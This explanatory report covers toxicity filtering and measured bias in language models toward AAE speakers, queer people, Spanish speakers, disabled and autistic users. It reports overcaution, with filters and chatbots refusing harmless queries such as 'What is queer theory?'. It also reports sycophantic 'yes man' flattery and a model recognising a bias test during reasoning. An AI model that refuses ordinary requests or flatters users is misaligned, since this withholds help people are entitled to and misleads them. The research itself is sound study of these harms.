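# How generative language models treat marginalised communities, and how toxicity filtering changes it

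## What toxicity filtering is and where it acts

A generative language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots, search assistants and writing tools run on such models. The models learn from text on the internet, including insults and slurs, and can reproduce what they learned. Developers therefore use toxicity filtering, which means using software to find abusive text and then remove, block or replace it.

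Toxicity filters make mistakes that affect some groups more than others. *Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024) points out that toxicity scoring gives many false positives (harmless texts flagged as harmful) for language that marginalised communities use. The paper names three kinds: African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak; the mock rudeness some queer people use with one another; and identity terms, which are words that name a group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "transgender". In the paper's example, someone asks a chatbot "What is queer theory?" and gets no answer because the filter has blocked it.

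### How a chatbot is made

Developers first collect and clean an immense body of text, called the training corpus. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, whenever it predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not consistently polite, so it may well continue a quarrel if given the opening of one.

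Preference training comes next. People judge the model's answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model to give the kinds of answer they prefer. At this stage the model learns to respond like a polite assistant, which includes declining some requests. The developer then deploys the model in a product with a chat window, perhaps web search, and often a filter that checks what users type and what the model writes back.

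### Five places where a filter can act

The question about queer theory can run into trouble at five places along this route.

The earliest place filtering can act is the training corpus. A developer can drop every page that contains a word on a blocklist or that a toxicity classifier (a model that scores text for toxicity) rates too high. If the filter removes essays on queer theory, the model never learns from them, and no setting in the finished product can restore them.

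A developer can also intervene while the model writes, by steering its output. Google DeepMind (2021) listed steering, along with further training of a finished model, among the known ways to reduce toxic output. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and steering lowers the probability of words that seem to lead towards toxic text. The user still gets an answer, but it may leave out the word "queer" or go off topic.

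A guard model is a model, separate from the chatbot, that labels text safe or unsafe while the system is in use. It can check the user's question, the chatbot's answer or both. Older systems do the same job with a toxicity classifier and a cut-off score.

A chatbot can also refuse all or part of a request without an outside filter. This behaviour comes from training and is stored in the model's weights, so it is harder to find and adjust than a cut-off in separate software.

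The last component is the fixed default message that a product displays in place of an answer it has blocked. This message doesn't affect which texts get through, but it does affect what the user learns, which is usually very little. In a small pilot study by Chien and colleagues, the message was a short tag announcing a safe response, followed by "I don't know", with nothing about what in the answer had set off the filter.

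Most products use several of these at once. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. This makes sense against abuse, but it also increases the chance that harmless text is blocked. Suppose an answer must pass three filters, each of which wrongly blocks 5% of harmless answers, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one filter blocks a given harmless answer is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the filters learned from similar data, their errors will overlap and the total will be lower, but every filter will then tend to block the same kinds of text, and so the same people.

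### What a toxicity score measures

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service from Jigsaw, a technology unit inside Google's parent company Alphabet. It defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition concerns the effect on a reader, whereas hate speech involves discrimination against a group. A rude comment about a referee can be toxic without being hate speech, and a calmly worded sentence can demean a whole people without sounding rude.

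Perspective's classifier gives a text a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a reader would call the text toxic, not how bad the text is. As Chien and colleagues explain, Jigsaw had people mark short texts as toxic or not toxic and then averaged their marks. The classifier learned to predict that average for new text, so a score of 0.7 means that about seven readers in ten would be expected to object. A mild insult that everybody recognises could score 0.9, while a vicious coded remark that half the readers miss could score 0.5.

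Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists other attributes, including insult, threat, identity attack and "severe toxicity". Their scores are also probabilities, so a high severe-toxicity score means that readers would probably agree that the text is severely toxic.

The filter blocks a text *c* when the classifier's score for it, *H(c)*, is at or above a threshold *h* chosen by the developer. Lowering the threshold blocks more abuse but also more harmless text. The choice of *h* depends on how the developer weighs letting an insult reach a user against blocking a harmless answer, and different users would weigh the two differently.

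Averaging can also hide disagreement. The raters saw each text without the conversation it came from and could answer only yes or no, so a score of 0.5 may mean that everyone finds the text borderline or that readers are sharply divided. If the members of a small group find a phrase friendly and most outsiders find it offensive, the average will mostly reflect the outsiders' view.

### From comment sections to language models

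Jigsaw released Perspective in February 2017 for the comment sections of publishers' websites. The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia tested it first, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). A site's software sent a reader's comment to Perspective through an API and got back a score. Jigsaw intended moderators to review the comments that the tool flagged, and they could overrule a bad score.

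By 2021 Perspective handled about 500 million requests a day. Around the same time, according to OODA Loop, Jigsaw's engineers noticed that traffic would sometimes spike. AI developers had found a second use for the tool. In an interview for Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to test their models' output and reduce harmful training data. The tool was built to flag individual comments for moderators, but it was now scoring text in bulk, often without anyone reviewing each case.

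RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings, some of which tend to draw toxic continuations, became the standard method for testing. The model completes each opening 25 times, Perspective scores the completions, and the researchers average over all the openings. The results depend on which version of Perspective is used. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes how researchers rescored completions that older models had already produced and got different results, because Jigsaw had retrained Perspective in the meantime. If a model looks less toxic than its predecessor in a published comparison, the reason may just be that it was scored with a later version of Perspective.

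According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026, and the company will not offer direct help with migration. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. That may be true of publishers, but researchers lose more because they will no longer be able to rescore old text or score new models on the same scale as years of published results.

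Dependence on one private tool also caused problems before the closure. Outsiders could show that Perspective scored some communities' language too high, but they could not trace the cause because Jigsaw did not document who its raters were or what instructions they had. Developers who filtered a corpus with Perspective and then used it to evaluate the finished model could not tell from the scores what the filter had wrongly removed, because both steps had the same errors. Jigsaw did publish more about its classifier's biases than its closed competitors have about theirs, and Perspective's long record of faults partly reflects how much people could inspect.

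### Three kinds of harm

Complaints that a model "treats a group badly" can refer to quite different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Researchers call it representational harm when a model describes a group badly, which can happen without any slurs. The review *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) includes the example of a language model that refers to "women doctors", as though doctors were men by default.

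A model can also serve some groups worse than others. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) defines a quality-of-service harm as a system working less well for people because of social characteristics such as ethnicity or gender identity, and includes the extra effort they must put in. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems perform worse in languages with little digital presence than in English, so the same question can get a poorer answer in those languages.

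Finally, a filter can suppress a group's own speech. For example, a classifier may mislabel a Black user's ordinary post in AAE as abuse because of the dialect, and the filter then removes it. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lost in Moderation* that such errors silence people and reduce their participation.

Toxicity filtering aims mainly at the first harm, and only at its ruder forms. It can make the other two worse. A corpus filter that removes pages in AAE along with abusive ones leaves a model with less of the dialect to learn from, and a strict output filter then blocks some of the AAE the model still produces. A developer who reports only a fall in average toxicity would miss these effects.

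### Reclaimed language

Suppression is hardest to judge with reclaimed language, which consists of slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves for pride or solidarity. The best-known example in English is "queer", which first meant odd. Drawing on dictionary evidence, Chien and colleagues date the sense "homosexual" to 1894 and the derogatory use to 1914. By the late twentieth century activists had reclaimed the word as a name for themselves that covered fluid gender and sexuality, and it later appeared in the titles of television programmes such as *Queer as Folk* and *Queer Eye*.

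Both the insulting and reclaimed uses are common today, and people within the communities concerned disagree about whether reclamation has worked and who may take part in it. Someone who first heard "queer" shouted as an insult in the street may not want to hear it from a chatbot, even in a friendly tone. Chien and colleagues argue that communities are not monolithic, and that assuming all their members read a word alike can itself be a form of erasure. Asking "the community" for a list of approved words would therefore not solve the problem.

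A fixed classifier handles such a history poorly. It is trained on judgements that people made at one time, mostly without knowing who was speaking to whom, and it keeps applying them as usage changes, an effect Chien and colleagues call a "value lock". Their claim that platforms' scoring systems treat "queer" only as a pejorative is probably too sweeping, since a classifier scores the whole text and developers can retrain it. Vasserman told Tech Brew that Jigsaw had added harmless examples of words like "gay" and "Muslim" for this reason. But developers decide when to retrain, and the speakers have no part in it.

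### The same people on both sides

The communities that need protection from abuse are largely the same ones that suffer from the filters. Jared Cohen, then head of Jigsaw, said that online toxicity "disproportionately impacts marginalized groups", and this was a large part of the case for building Perspective. The same disproportionate abuse also causes some of the filters' errors. Some identities attract so much harassment that their names appear constantly in abusive text, so a filter that removes the abuse can also remove ordinary talk about them.

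Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. The services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate. All five missed implicit hate (hate expressed through stereotypes or coded language), especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged too much harmless material: reclaimed slurs, replies that argued against hate, and content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did somewhat better than the rest.

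Changing the threshold cannot fix the problem when a classifier scores a harmless text as more toxic than a harmful one. Suppose a friendly message with a reclaimed slur scores 0.8, and a sentence that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin, with no slur or group name in it, scores 0.3. (The scores are invented; the racist sentence paraphrases one from a research dataset.) Any threshold low enough to stop the racist sentence also stops the friendly message.

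## Controlled tests of how models treat different groups

A Black user who gets a poor answer from a chatbot usually can't tell whether a filter removed something, the model handles African American English (AAE) badly, or the question was just hard. Researchers separate these explanations with matched pairs of requests that ask for the same thing but differ in one respect, such as the dialect, the language or the speaker's accent. If the answers keep differing over many pairs, the difficulty of the questions can't be the reason.

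### A worked pair: voting by post

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the non-profit research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six chatbot models on paired questions such as "Can I vote by mail in Minnesota?" and "¿Puedo votar por correo en Minnesota?" The researchers first used official sources to write a full answer, with the deadlines, steps and exceptions a voter would need. They then put the question to each model with web search switched on and no earlier conversation. They coded each answer as accurate and complete, correct at the core but missing information without which the voter could lose their vote, out of date, or wrong. For example, if both answers are "yes" but only the English one gives the deadline for returning the ballot, the Spanish answer gets the second code.

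A single pair proves little, because a model's output is partly random and might include the deadline on the next run. The researchers therefore asked the question about ten states. About 77% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones. Meta's model, Muse Spark, gave a complete answer in Spanish only for Arizona.

This question showed an unusually wide gap. Across all 15 ordinary voter questions per state, 71% of the 900 English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the 900 Spanish answers. Every model did worse in Spanish, but the size of the drop varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. Nearly two thirds of the overall drop came from omissions, which voters would have had no obvious way to notice because the Spanish answers weren't shorter. Outdated and wrong answers also rose, from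 12% in English to 18% in Spanish.

The gap almost disappeared when the researchers asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections. The models rebutted 91% of these in English and 89% in Spanish. News outlets and fact-checkers had covered many of the claims at length, which probably helped in both languages, but a chatbot that rebuts a well-known false claim in Spanish can evidently still leave out a local deadline.

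The 16-point gap is not a national estimate, because De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where models were most likely to make mistakes. They ran each prompt only once. They reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which may lack the instructions and safeguards of the consumer apps. They tested no language other than Spanish, though they expect similar gaps in other languages.

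An earlier investigation, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, found the same kind of disparity using 25 election questions and five models. In one pair of answers, Google's Gemini told the English speaker that voter fraud was "incredibly rare" but gave the Spanish speaker a list of methods for rooting it out.

### The same problem in another dialect

People had to grade the election answers, and graders can disagree, a problem that questions with one correct answer avoid. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, used a benchmark called ReDial, in which each mathematics, algorithm, logic or planning problem appears in both standard American English and AAE. Across nine fairly small open models, the AAE wording lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points. Yang also altered the standard versions by swapping, inserting or deleting letters and scrambling the capitals,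 and translated them into other languages. None of these changes lowered accuracy by more than 1.23 points. Removing about 15% of a sentence's characters therefore reduced accuracy less than writing it in fluent AAE.

Small models might be expected to struggle with dialect, but Yang found an accuracy gap in every model family and size tested, including GPT-5.5.

Some tests have found much larger drops. Pan, Choi and colleagues, in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, turned multiple-choice questions into several non-standard dialects and saw accuracy fall by up to 20%. Three features accounted for most of the loss in several of the dialects: "it" where standard English has "there" (as in "it's a man outside"), a missing form of "to be" ("she tired") and "y'all". Developers can test for three features much more easily than for a whole dialect. The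 20% is the worst result and Yang's 3.09 points is an average, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to.

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models gave less accurate answers and simpler explanations for AAE prompts than for standard English ones, especially in the social sciences and humanities. A language model produced the AAE prompts by converting standard English text. Conversion makes it easy to produce thousands of pairs, but the converter may put a feature of AAE where no speaker would, in which case the test partly measures how models handle bad imitations of AAE. Yang recommends collecting the text from native speakers.

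Yang also looked for the source of the gap in the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. All nine base models had a higher loss on the AAE versions, by 0.56 on average. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so it was about 75% higher (e^0.56 ≈ 1.75). This is roughly as if the model were choosing among 75% more equally likely continuations at each step.

One possible cause of the accuracy gap was the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it. Tokenizers cut AAE into about 0.07 more pieces per word. But when Yang made the models read text one character at a time, the gap narrowed in four models and widened in five. The tokenizer may add to the gap when a model is in use, but it doesn't explain most of it.

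Yang also computed how each text would change a model's weights if the model trained on it, and compared these changes on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Pairs of unrelated texts in standard English scored 0.57 on average, but the standard and AAE versions of the same problem scored only 0.35, so dialect affected the update more than content did. This suggests that what a model learns from standard English may carry over poorly to AAE, although Yang didn't train any models to test this directly.

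Preference training doesn't seem to correct the imbalance. Developers often guide this training with a reward model, which scores candidate answers. Eight of the ten reward models that Yang tested scored the two dialects differently, but the differences were small, and the favoured dialect changed with the subject. On average, they scored standard English higher for algorithm problems and AAE higher for planning.

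Wording can affect chatbots' responses within standard English too. In *When 'I think' costs you*, Dobson (2026) reported on research in which chatbots wrote less polished workplace text when prompts used language more common among women.

### When the model judges the writer

In the tests above, the model helps the person who asks. Employers and landlords also use models to screen applicants, and then an applicant's writing becomes evidence about them.

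Sociolinguists developed the matched-guise technique in the 1960s. Listeners rate recordings of a speaker who says the same thing in different accents or dialects, often without knowing that it is one person. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the technique to language models in a 2024 *Nature* paper. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models in that study linked writers of African American English (AAE) tweets to negative traits such as "dirty" and "lazy" more often than writers of standard English. Larger models and training on human feedback did not remove the effect. According to the *Nature* paper's abstract, as reproduced by the AI inclusion project We Count, feedback training could widen the gap between open and hidden prejudice, because models learned to conceal the stereotypes on the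 surface.

Hofmann's team tested models that developers have since replaced, and mostly asked about one text at a time. Kondapally and colleagues tested what happens when a model compares two people. They used 2,019 AAE tweets that paid workers had rewritten in standard English. Three models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini) rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, laziness and politeness. The prompt contained either a single tweet or both versions together.

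The researchers summarised the differences with Cohen's *d*, which is the average difference between the paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the standard version scores 0.3 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, *d* is 0.6. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

When the models rated one tweet at a time, many of the effects were small or moderate. All three models rated the standard version as more articulate, with *d* between about 0.59 and 0.69, while ratings of determination were almost the same for both versions. The gaps mostly grew when the models compared the two versions side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effects rose by about 52% on average and were large for every trait except determination. Side-by-side comparison is the condition closest to shortlisting, where a model has to rank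 one applicant above another. However, other versions of LLaMA showed smaller side-by-side effects, so the gaps may not grow for every model.

Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a model rates one AAE tweet a point too high and another a point too low, the mean difference is zero. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also averaged the size of the differences, regardless of which dialect they favoured. This measure was above zero for every model and trait, even when the models rated each tweet on its own.

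They then tried to train the bias out of LLaMA by teaching it to give each AAE tweet the scores it had already given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half the traits but grew for some others. The gains didn't hold reliably when the model compared tweets side by side, so a developer who checked only single ratings could easily overestimate the improvement.

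The results from the tweet pairs may partly reflect differences in formality. A worker who rewrites a casual tweet in standard English may also make it tidier and more formal, and a human rater might well call that version more "sophisticated". Formality is a less convincing explanation for judgments of laziness or stupidity. Still, a comparison of AAE with standard American English mixes at least two things: the race a reader might infer and the prestige of the dialect.

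Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji at Dalhousie University designed a test to separate the effect of a dialect's prestige from that of the speaker's inferred race or nationality. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Nigerian Standard English is a prestige variety whose speakers are mostly Black. If models treated it like standard American English and marked down only AAE and Nigerian Pidgin, prestige would be the more likely cause. If they marked down all three, inferred race or nationality would be more likely.

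Ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) judged writers of different dialects as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, using words such as "reliable" and "shady". Across more than half a million scored judgements, the researchers found that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. The experiment did not involve real applications, in which a landlord's software would also have an income and a rental history. This extra information might or might not weaken the effect of dialect.

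### Accents

A voice reveals more about a speaker than text does, and the speaker can't easily hide that information. Speech models process recordings directly, so they may respond to it.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested the advice speech models gave to speakers with six accents. LFM2-Audio had the largest gap of any model: its answers to a Southern British accent scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than its answers to an Eastern European one. For Qwen3-Omni, the best model overall, the spread was 0.14. Respectfulness hardly varied, with 88% of paired comparisons ending in a tie. When a judging model instead picked the best and worst answers from small groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. Any accent penalty in open advice is small on average and depends heavily on the model.

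The benchmark *VIBE* (2026) measured how far models' answers shift with a speaker's accent across several kinds of task. Accent affected advice most, with an average bias score of 8.25, and reviews of job candidates least, at 1.97. These figures come from a corpus of only 24 speakers, but the models ranked similarly on a second corpus with different accents (a rank correlation of 0.76). The score does not establish that one group got worse advice, since a model might suggest different cities to two speakers and serve both equally well.

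In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), the speaker's gender had little effect on the nine speech models, but the language and the order of the answer options had strong effects. An accent study that didn't shuffle its answer options could mistake the effect of their order for bias.

### Stereotypes that don't show in the answer

Psychologists have long tried to measure associations that people won't report or don't notice. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as quickly as they can, for instance by grouping men with career and women with family, and then the reverse. Slower sorting with the reversed pairs suggests that the stereotyped pairs come more easily.

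Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted this test to models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They measured the length of this reasoning in tokens (pieces of text) instead of measuring reaction time. In their illustration, a model classified "Steve" after 64 tokens when told to put men with career, and after 192 when told to put men with family. They ran ten such tests on five models, with 20 phrasings of each instruction.

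OpenAI's o3-mini used more reasoning tokens on the counter-stereotypical version in nine of the ten tests, with *d* between 0.53 and 1.26. On average it used about 53% more. DeepSeek-R1 showed a weaker form of the same pattern in eight tests, with *d* between 0.12 and 0.72. On the race and gender tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the instruction matched the stereotype. Its reasoning often discussed bias and sometimes named the test. Lee and Lai suspect that its safety training caused the reversal, though they found that recognising the test didn't neatly explain the pattern.

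The test detects associations learned from text, some of which describe social stereotypes, but the token counts are not a measure of prejudice. The models also needed more reasoning to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, and those pairings have nothing to do with social groups. Nor does the test show whether a woman asking for career advice would get a worse answer. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis because they were longer than ordinary answers and would have distorted the counts.

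In a related test, the model must choose one of two names for each word in a list. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the test by adding the shares of stereotypical choices in two word categories and subtracting 1. If a model assigns "Julia" to 80% of the home words and "Ben" to 90% of the work words, it scores 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. A model that chose at random would score about 0.

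As the paper's title says, step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in some cases. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found no significant reduction from reasoning across ten models. They measured average bias scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. They also found that stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. This is better evidence of harm than an association score alone, though the decisions were simulated and a correlation can't show that the associations caused the choices.

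### Why the results differ

Taken separately, the accent study of open advice might suggest that models treat people almost equally, while the tweet ratings might suggest the opposite. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked the models to produce.

A rating task forces a model to express even a slight bias as a number, while in an open answer the same bias may appear only as a missing detail, or not at all. But scoring does not always reveal more bias than chat. *VIBE* found that accents shifted advice far more than they shifted candidate reviews, possibly because advice has more room to vary. The choice of measure matters here as much as the task, since a test of whether answers changed will usually detect more than a test of whether they got worse.

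How a prompt signals identity also matters. A name or group label adds only a word or two, so any difference in the response has to come from what the model associates with that word. Dialect affects the whole text, so it can evoke a stereotype and also make the request harder for the model to process. Yang's accuracy gap may be due entirely to this difficulty, whereas a lower rating for intelligence looks more like the effect of a stereotype.

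When Kondapally and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini which tweet was in AAE and showed both versions together, the gaps grew. When they showed one tweet at a time, the label made less difference and even reduced the effects for DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA. Whether a label triggers caution or a stereotype seems to depend on the model and the task. This complicates the view, encouraged by Hofmann's results, that safety training suppresses open prejudice but leaves hidden prejudice alone.

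Averages can also hide large gaps. In the election study, the average gap was 16 points, but it was 35 for the question about voting by post, and the gap for Muse Spark was about three times that for GPT-5.5. A small average gap is good for most users, but someone who relies on the worst model for the worst-served question may still face a large one. However, if researchers compare enough models, states and questions, some gap will look dramatic by chance, particularly if they run each prompt only once. It is therefore worth checking whether anyone has repeated an extreme result before basing a policy on it.

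### What filtering cannot explain

Most kinds of filter can't explain Yang's loss measurements. To measure loss, a researcher feeds a text to the model and records the probability it assigns to each token. The model writes no answer, so an output filter has nothing to block and the model has no request to refuse. The base models also hadn't been through preference training. A pretraining filter is still a possible cause, since the models would predict AAE worse if developers had removed many AAE pages from the corpus. But they would also predict it worse if the web contained little AAE to begin with, and Yang's experiments can't distinguish the two.

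A separate filter doesn't seem to explain the tweet ratings either, because a filter only passes or blocks a text and can't lower an articulation score from 4 to 3. Training is harder to rule out. If Lee and Lai are right about Claude, safety training can change how a model handles stereotypes, and it could presumably raise or lower ratings.

Toxicity filtering is unlikely to explain the problems with the Spanish election answers, because users did get answers and a ballot deadline contains no offensive language. Retrieval is a more likely cause. Some answers to the ordinary voter questions cited no source, probably because the model had not searched the web. Only a third of these answers were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were.

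The accent results suggest a limit on what filtering could fix. The advice in *The Voice Behind the Words* was about equally polite to everyone, and the differences were in how helpful it was. A toxicity classifier would give the more and less helpful answers similarly low scores and let both through.

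## What communities say about using these systems

Matched pairs can show that a model answers two groups differently, but researchers have to ask people in those groups whether they mind and whether they have a better source of answers. Most studies that ask are small, and many recruit people who already use the technology, so they are better evidence of what people complain about than of how common each complaint is.

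### Why people use chatbots they distrust

Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (*I had nobody to turn to*, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on mental health, gender and sexual health, and relationships. Participants read 15 scenarios and explained whether they had used, or would use, a chatbot for each purpose. LGBTQ+ participants were about 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used one than the others. This estimate is imprecise because the comparison group had only 13 people (the 95% interval runs from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely).

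Many participants thought chatbots were less biased than the people around them. One lesbian participant, who lived in a rural, religious area, preferred to ask "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot". Others couldn't afford a therapist or had nobody to ask. Controlled tests provide little evidence that models are unbiased, but these participants were comparing the chatbot with their neighbours, and it may well have been the better choice.

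Only a third of transgender participants felt positive about chatbots overall, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ participants. Oliver Haimson of the University of Michigan encountered the same distrust when his team was asking transgender people about augmented reality. AI "just kept coming up", he told The Advocate for *Can queer people trust AI*. Hobbs and colleagues report that in the team's subsequent national survey, transgender and non-binary people viewed AI more negatively than cisgender people did.

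Some participants kept their identity from the chatbot. One transgender man feared the chatbot might be connected to a government effort to track people like him, though he himself called this "conspiracy stuff". Tests that state the user's identity in the prompt can't measure how well a model serves someone who leaves it out.

According to research reviewed in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), disabled people adopted language models early and use them heavily. In one of those studies, autistic workers described a model as "the only thing I can trust" for help with communication. People who rely on a chatbot this much are harmed more when it works poorly for them.

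### Stereotyped portrayals

The best-known study of disabled people's reactions dates from 2023. For *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled participants. A moderator typed an opening such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities doing their job" into a chatbot, and participants then steered the conversation with their own questions.

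Participants objected to familiar plots but rarely called the answers toxic. These plots included the able-bodied rescuer and what disabled people call "inspiration porn", in which a disabled person's ordinary life exists to inspire everyone else. During the pilot, people labelled answers as stereotypes more often than as toxic or hateful, so the researchers added a question about stereotypes to their follow-up survey. A toxicity classifier would be unlikely to flag a warm story about a brave wheelchair user.

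Text analysis supports part of this complaint. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) found that models writing about disability often replaced pain, suffering and depression with positive language, and warned that this marginalises people who are suffering.

*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) combines a controlled test with interviews. The researchers wrote dilemmas based on 12 stereotypes of autistic people. In one, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. The researchers first checked that the advice depended on whether the user claimed the stereotypical trait or its opposite. They then removed the trait and compared the advice given when the user did and did not mention being autistic. If mentioning autism shifted the advice in the same direction as the trait had, the model was treating the user as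 though the stereotype were true.

In a study of 345,000 answers from six models, four stereotypes about autistic people affected the advice that most of the models gave. The models steered users who mentioned autism away from social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance more often than users who didn't. The researchers then interviewed 11 autistic people about the results. Some found the cautious advice affirming because it took their needs seriously. Others called it infantilising and worried that it would keep vulnerable people from the contact they wanted.

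The study needed both the interviews and the audit. Users see only the advice given to them, so no interviewee could have noticed from their own chats that the same question gets a different answer without the word "autistic". The audit could measure this difference but could not establish whether it was harmful. A developer who simply removed it would take away something that some interviewees valued.

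### Lectures and flattery

Complaints about tone are less consistent. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), 190 participants judged hostile comments aimed at disabled people and read language models' explanations of what was wrong with the comments. The models identified some of the bias, but their explanations relied on wrong assumptions and seemed judgemental when they should have been educational.

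Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) found a more favourable response in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*. Disabled participants read notes on ableist language, some written by GPT-4o and others by trained members of the disability community. They agreed equally with both but preferred the model's, which they found more consistent and easier to read, although they valued the emotional depth of the human ones. The tasks differed, which may explain some of the disagreement, since an impersonal manner is probably better suited to correcting a phrase than to explaining an insult.

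Participants in Hobbs and colleagues' study complained more about chatbots flattering them than lecturing them. One said chatbots tended to act like a "yes man", and another feared that constant agreement would stop people from questioning their own behaviour. Others wanted chatbots to agree with them. A non-binary transgender participant said that looking for affirmation elsewhere could be "long, disheartening, and even transphobic", even among LGBTQ people. Several participants also found the advice generic, and complained mainly that chatbots didn't know enough about their situation. Stock warnings would presumably make the advice seem more generic.

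### Having to rewrite in standard English

Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them write. Each participant spent three minutes typing gossip in Google Docs as if texting a best friend, then discussed its corrections. Several said that autocorrect on their phones mangled their slang. One expected "fleek" (from "on fleek", meaning perfect) to be changed to "flake", because such tools weren't "built for us". Another described a colleague who texted in African American English but wasn't comfortable using it with ChatGPT. Many participants still valued the tools for making their writing sound more professional.

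Autocorrect and chatbots can both push people towards code-switching, which means changing how they speak or write to suit the listener. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of speech recognition in four American communities, found that African American participants in Atlanta and Native American participants in Tucson were the most aware of this burden.

The interviews fit Yang's finding that models solve fewer problems when the wording is in AAE. They also show that speakers put effort into switching to standard English before typing, which accuracy scores don't measure. A speaker who switches should get the more accurate answers and would look well served in a log of conversations, because the log wouldn't record that effort.

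### Being imitated

Basoah and colleagues tested replies in AAE by asking ChatGPT to continue each participant's gossip in the same voice. One participant gave the result an "A for effort". Another found it "almost disrespectful" and compared it to the dialogue of Black characters in films from the 1970s. Two others wanted AI tools to support AAE and thought this would make the tools more inclusive.

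Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) later ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, with 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An assistant offered suggestions, which they could accept or ignore. It used standard English for one video and the participant's own variety for the other. The suggestions were scripted, so participants did not interact with a live model.

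The AAE speakers preferred the standard English assistant (*d* = 0.44), trusted it slightly more (*d* = 0.19) and accepted its suggestions a little more often (*d* = 0.12). Queer slang speakers had no clear preference. The slang assistant gave them a stronger sense that someone was there, but also frustrated them more. Their comments ranged from "I enjoy being called diva!" to a complaint that the assistant was making a mockery of LGBT people.

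Some AAE speakers said the AAE assistant sounded as though it couldn't speak "proper English". Their preference may therefore partly reflect the dialect's low prestige. Several participants also pointed out that a quiz is an odd occasion for slang.

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which style of English they wanted a language model to use in seven scenarios, including email, text messages and customer service. Most answers favoured either standard English or an option to switch between it and African American English. Participants wanted standard English for email, but were more open to automatic matching of their own style in text messages.

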